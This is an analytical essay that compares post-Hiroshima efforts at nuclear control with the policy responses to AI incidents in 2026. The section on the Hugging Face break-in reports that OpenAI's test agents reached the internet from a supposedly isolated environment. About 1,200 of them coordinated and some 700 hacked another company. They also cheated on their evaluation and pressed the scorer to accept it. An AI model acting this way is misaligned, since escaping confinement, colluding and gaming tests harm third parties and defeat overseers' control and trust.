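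But even in 1986, the accident did not make governments more open about their nuclear weapons, as it had about their power stations. Berthold Moser, another contributor to the 2006 volume, explains that the notification convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may choose to. He attributes this to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules for their armed forces. India complained about the exclusion when it signed the convention.

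If an AI accident followed the same pattern, governments would probably start with a duty to report incidents. Military AI would be exempt.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe listed the main ways the nuclear case is a poor analogy for AI. The last column of the table adds what each difference would probably mean for international control.

| Difference | Atomic weapons in the 1940s | AI | Control of AI would be |
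|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | The world had seen two ruined cities | Governments may have to act before any comparable harm | Harder |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Mostly harder |
| Verification | Tests and materials are fairly easy to detect | Checking is harder and would disrupt more industry | Harder |
| Secrecy | States guarded the technology closely | Many people in many countries have it | Harder |
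| Economic use | Small and uncertain | Already large and widespread | Harder |
| Understanding the danger | Obvious | Subtle, and can sound fantastic | Harder |
| Preventing accidents | Easier, because a bomb does not adapt | Harder, because an AI may | Harder |
| Military value | Levels off once a country can be sure of striking back | No obvious limit | Harder |
| Historical moment | The end of a world war | No such war | Uncertain |
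| The rival powers | Opposed systems that knew little about each other | More in common, and better informed | Easier |

Most of these differences make the outlook for AI worse than it was for the bomb. The difference in military value may matter most, because a nuclear power eventually has enough weapons to deter an attack and can safely accept limits. If more capable AI always brings a further advantage, the rivals may never reach that point.

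Visible harm may matter less to the case for international control than it seems. American officials argued for control of the bomb in 1945 without citing the deaths in Hiroshima. Their successors could argue for control of AI even if it had not destroyed a city, although they might have more trouble getting people to listen.

The role of private companies could make international control harder to achieve for AI than for the bomb in one way and easier in another. In 1946 the American government owned every plant and every bomb it was offering to give up. A government today would have to bring its own companies under control before it could promise anything about them. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments only two. But the American government had to judge Hiroshima after carrying out the attack itself.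 After an AI accident, a government could blame a company, which might be much easier than blaming itself.

The end of the war made people readier to consider radical plans, but it also left two victorious armies facing each other in Europe. A peacetime AI disaster would come without that readiness and perhaps without that confrontation. Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement that today's powers have more in common dates from 2021, so it is one of the less secure entries on the list.

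### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities. Making bomb material takes steps that a peaceful power station does not need, so inspectors can look for those steps. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Once a company releases a model openly, almost nothing can stop it from spreading, and users can remove its safeguards cheaply. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that the great cost of nuclear weapons limited them to a few owners, who could coordinate more easily as a result.

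Other critics worry that the comparison misleads people. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that it encourages unrealistic hopes of stopping the spread of AI models. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* objects to comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and cautions against a return to the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. If AI's harms build up gradually, they may never produce the shared moment that the LessWrong essay's argument depends on.

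Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, accept most of the differences but think they matter less than critics suppose. AI runs on physical chips that need space and electricity, and the United States already controls exports of the most advanced ones. The main lesson they draw from nuclear history is that an international agency needs both technical skill and enough independence to contradict powerful members. They think the IAEA has worked well because it has both. In 2003, for example, it contradicted a powerful member by reporting that it had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. They add that the world cannot wait 12 years for an AI equivalent.

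*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The history also provides ideas about deterrence and makes it acceptable to discuss proposals that would otherwise sound extreme. These are good reasons to study 1946, but they do not support using Hiroshima to forecast how governments would react to an AI disaster.

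Hatz found several works that criticize the parallel by contrasting today's disagreement about AI risk with a "unified response" to the bombing of Hiroshima. In fact, governments agreed to set up a UN commission but then rejected each other's plans, so this criticism makes the two cases look more different than they are. Klyman and Piliero similarly call nuclear governance a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, despite the long delay between them.

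### What one failed attempt can show

A smaller AI disaster might still lead to international control even though Hiroshima did not, because a shock with more deaths does not always do more for control. The bombing of Hiroshima killed far more people than Castle Bravo or Chernobyl, but it also made the weapon look useful, which weakened it as a warning. Both of the smaller disasters helped bring about agreements, though these required governments to give up much less than the 1946 plans would have.

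The argument is more convincing when controlling AI is as demanding as controlling the bomb was in 1946. If rivals must open their laboratories to each other and forgo an advantage they badly want, a disaster may make them more willing to try, but it will not remove those difficulties, however many people it kills.

Zaidi and Dafoe, on the other hand, advise against relying mainly on the outcome of the 1946 talks, because they are a single case and one large event could have changed how they ended. They prefer to study how the people involved formed their beliefs and reacted to new information. They suggest the proposals of 1920 to 1945 for international control of aviation as the next best comparison. Someone could go further and argue that a failure at the start of the Cold War, with Stalin on one side, shows almost nothing about AI.

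A single case like Hiroshima can't show how often disasters lead to good rules. It can disprove the claim that a terrible enough disaster is bound to produce them, but not the claim that strong rules need a disaster first.

Some reactions to Hiroshima also had little to do with the Cold War. Britain, an American ally, restarted its own bomb programme, and Congress shut both Britain and the Soviet Union out of American atomic secrets. If a country used an AI system to win a war, its allies might want a similar system as much as its enemies would.

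## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI called this a "warning shot". By 5 December the break-in had led to a pause in some of OpenAI's training, a lawsuit and many appeals for a slower pace. Congress had passed no law in response, and governments had signed no treaty. Some of what followed would probably have happened anyway, because governments and companies had started work on it in the spring.

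### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. The test computers should have had no connection to the internet, but the agents reached it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

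METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that should have been working separately coordinated the attack over several days. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote in the report that the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

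The practical damage was small. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, did not affect OpenAI's customers, and did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Judged by the eight conditions for a useful warning, the incident was sudden and easy to blame on AI, but hardly visceral for anyone outside the industry.

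It was also not the first sign of trouble. One of OpenAI's teams had seen some of the same behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. This supports Holly Elmore's point that people recognise a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean, and OpenAI's staff had far more of that background than any voter or minister.

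Other companies had similar problems that summer. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the Hugging Face break-in from that of the whole run of incidents.

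### What had started before July

The US government's attitude to AI had begun to change in April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says this news pushed the Trump administration to become the industry's gatekeeper. In early May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from the earlier policy of fast innovation without guardrails.

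The government then used powers it already had. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials decided it had similar abilities. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as two months of restrictions with few rules and little transparency.

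These export controls were the toughest limits Washington put on advanced AI that year, and they came before the break-in. In the terms used for 1945, officials were responding to the disclosure of a new ability, without any destruction. That counts against the idea that governments act only after a disaster. But export controls are meant to keep a technology out of foreign hands, and they can be a way of protecting a lead, as atomic secrecy was in 1946.

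### Responses that cite the incident

The incidents most clearly changed what OpenAI itself did. It paused part of the training of the models it was preparing for release, moved staff to security and safety, and began to require closer monitoring of its most capable models. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company described the cost and delay as significant, but it kept launching products. On 29 September it presented a range of new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

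On 3 September, five sponsors of AI safety laws already passed in New York, Illinois and California wrote that the recent incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They asked the AI companies to negotiate a shared limit on how fast they develop AI, which outsiders could verify. They did not see this as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to move faster than governments could.

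The White House also preferred to leave the next step to the companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. They also agreed to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, a promise Mascellino links to the summer's disclosures. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal requirements, although it states that laws might make sense later.

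After the incidents, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began an inquiry over the summer. In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on privacy as well as on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

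California's case is more direct. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If California wins, companies may have to test more carefully even if no legislature acts. But a court could take years to decide, and it would judge past conduct rather than limit what anyone may build.

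### Responses that only followed it

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

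In the passage of the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories worry that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also write that no company or country can risk slowing down alone. The passage does not mention Hugging Face, although the timing suggests that the break-in prompted the letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* traces the request to Anthropic's call in June for a verifiable way to pause.

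The break-in may still have persuaded more people to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said soon afterwards that the company might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. In the autumn of 1945, Stimson and the Scientific Panel likewise became bolder after a shock, but the arguments they wrote down had been available before it.

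Amodei's proposals also began before the break-in. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In a September essay, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and proposed three steps: evaluators working inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had similar ideas. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies agreed on shared safety standards.

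On 30 November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how quickly a company could use a much stronger model to build the next one, and let the government hold back dangerous training. Amodei still thinks a general pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

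The government's main new programme that summer, a voluntary review of advanced models, also came after the break-in but was not a response to it. Trump had ordered it in June with a deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Officials met the deadline and briefed the companies a few days later.

Talks with China had begun earlier too. In May the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In late September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and planned another round of talks for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The summer's events may well have influenced the choice of a channel for incidents. After Chernobyl, governments also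 started by agreeing to tell each other about accidents, but they did so in a treaty, while the US and China had only announced a plan.

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made the most ambitious international proposal. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is the danger raised in the employees' letter rather than the one the break-in revealed. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that he wanted international principles before a British AI law. That order could delay binding rules in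 Britain until other countries agree.

### Resistance and competition

Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company is trying to get rules that suit it and burden its smaller rivals. The plan would probably do some of this, since a big company can pay for audits more easily than a small one. But almost any safety rule would have the same effect, and that does not show that the danger is invented. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration briefed the largest companies on its August review rules and kept the rules private, which left it open to a similar complaint.

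Sacks had welcomed the September accord, which he said showed the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that by December Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". This is a little too strong, since the heads of several rival companies had backed the September call for a slowdown.

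Congress may be more willing to regulate AI than the White House. After the November elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but would have to overcome a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hoped this would produce lighter rules. The public seems to favour regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But it is easy to favour guardrails in a survey, and the popularity of a ban on atomic bombs in 1946 did little to settle the terms that Washington and Moscow would accept.

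The break-in also gave some companies a reason to spread AI more widely. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself, so it turned to Chinese ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations to form an alliance to develop open security tools. The alliance is a reasonable response to a real weakness in the defences, and also an example of an attack by AI increasing demand for AI, as the LessWrong essay on warning shots had predicted.

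There is less evidence that alarm made governments race harder. On the day of the accord Trump promised not to "stifle" AI, but he had wanted American dominance long before July. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington was seeking talks because it feared China was getting ahead, but they were describing a rivalry that already existed. No government is known to have reacted to the break-in with anything like Stalin's order of August 1945. One reason may be that the atomic bomb had apparently won a war, while the agents had embarrassed their owner.

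### How binding the responses were

| Type of response | Examples by 5 December 2026 | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | The state legislators' appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei's essays, Burnham's proposed compact | Explicit in the appeal, looser in the others |
| Voluntary steps | OpenAI's training pause, the White House accord, reviews of new models, the US–China incident channel | Explicit for the pause, likely for the accord, but the reviews and the US–China talks were planned earlier |
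| Inquiries and lawsuits | FTC subpoenas, California's suit | Direct for the suit, partial for the subpoenas |
| Binding domestic law | No new US federal law, though Congress had dozens of bills before it | Existing laws applied to the incident |
| Binding international agreement | None | None |

The European Union's AI Act shows how a law already in place can help when an incident occurs. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts the Act with US state laws, which recent assessments suggest may be poorly suited to such events, though LawAI is wary of giving the Act too much credit. The EU had its law ready before the break-in, which is the kind of preparation that Wilkinson and colleagues recommended.

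### The first months after Hiroshima

The United Nations created its Atomic Energy Commission 171 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. By 5 December 2026, only 137 days had passed since OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, so it is fairer to compare the two cases the same number of days after each event.

| Time since the event | After Hiroshima | After OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
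| 2 weeks | Stalin orders a crash programme | AI employees publish their letter |
| 10 weeks | Truman tells Congress he will open talks on control | The US and China agree on an incident channel, and six companies sign the accord |
| 15 weeks | The American, British and Canadian leaders call for a UN commission | The FTC confirms its subpoenas |
| 19 weeks | Byrnes is in Moscow to seek Soviet support | California has sued OpenAI, and Burnham has proposed a compact |
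| 25 weeks | The UN creates the commission | Due in early January 2027 |

Nineteen weeks after Hiroshima, there was no UN commission either. The two main rivals in 2026 had agreed on something about AI after nine weeks, whereas the Soviet Union did not join the call for a commission until late December 1945. But by week 19 the three Western leaders had asked for a commission to work out how to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. No group of governments had proposed anything as demanding for AI.

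The US government was also in a different position in 1945, when it owned the bomb and offered to negotiate about it. In 2026, the people who owned and built AI were asking for limits, and the government mostly told them to regulate themselves.

The number of deaths does not fully explain the difference in results. Hiroshima came at the end of a world war, when governments were already setting up the United Nations and had written plans for international control. By 2026 a UN forum on AI was already meeting in Geneva, so the lack of a new body means less than it would have in 1945. Speed is also a poor measure of success, since the UN commission was set up quickly and still failed.

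Nuclear accidents may be a better comparison than Hiroshima, because nobody intended the break-in. Governments agreed on two treaties within months of Chernobyl. The break-in led to nothing similar, but Chernobyl killed people and spread radiation across Europe. Three Mile Island, which caused no known deaths, is closer in scale, and it led only to voluntary guidelines at first.
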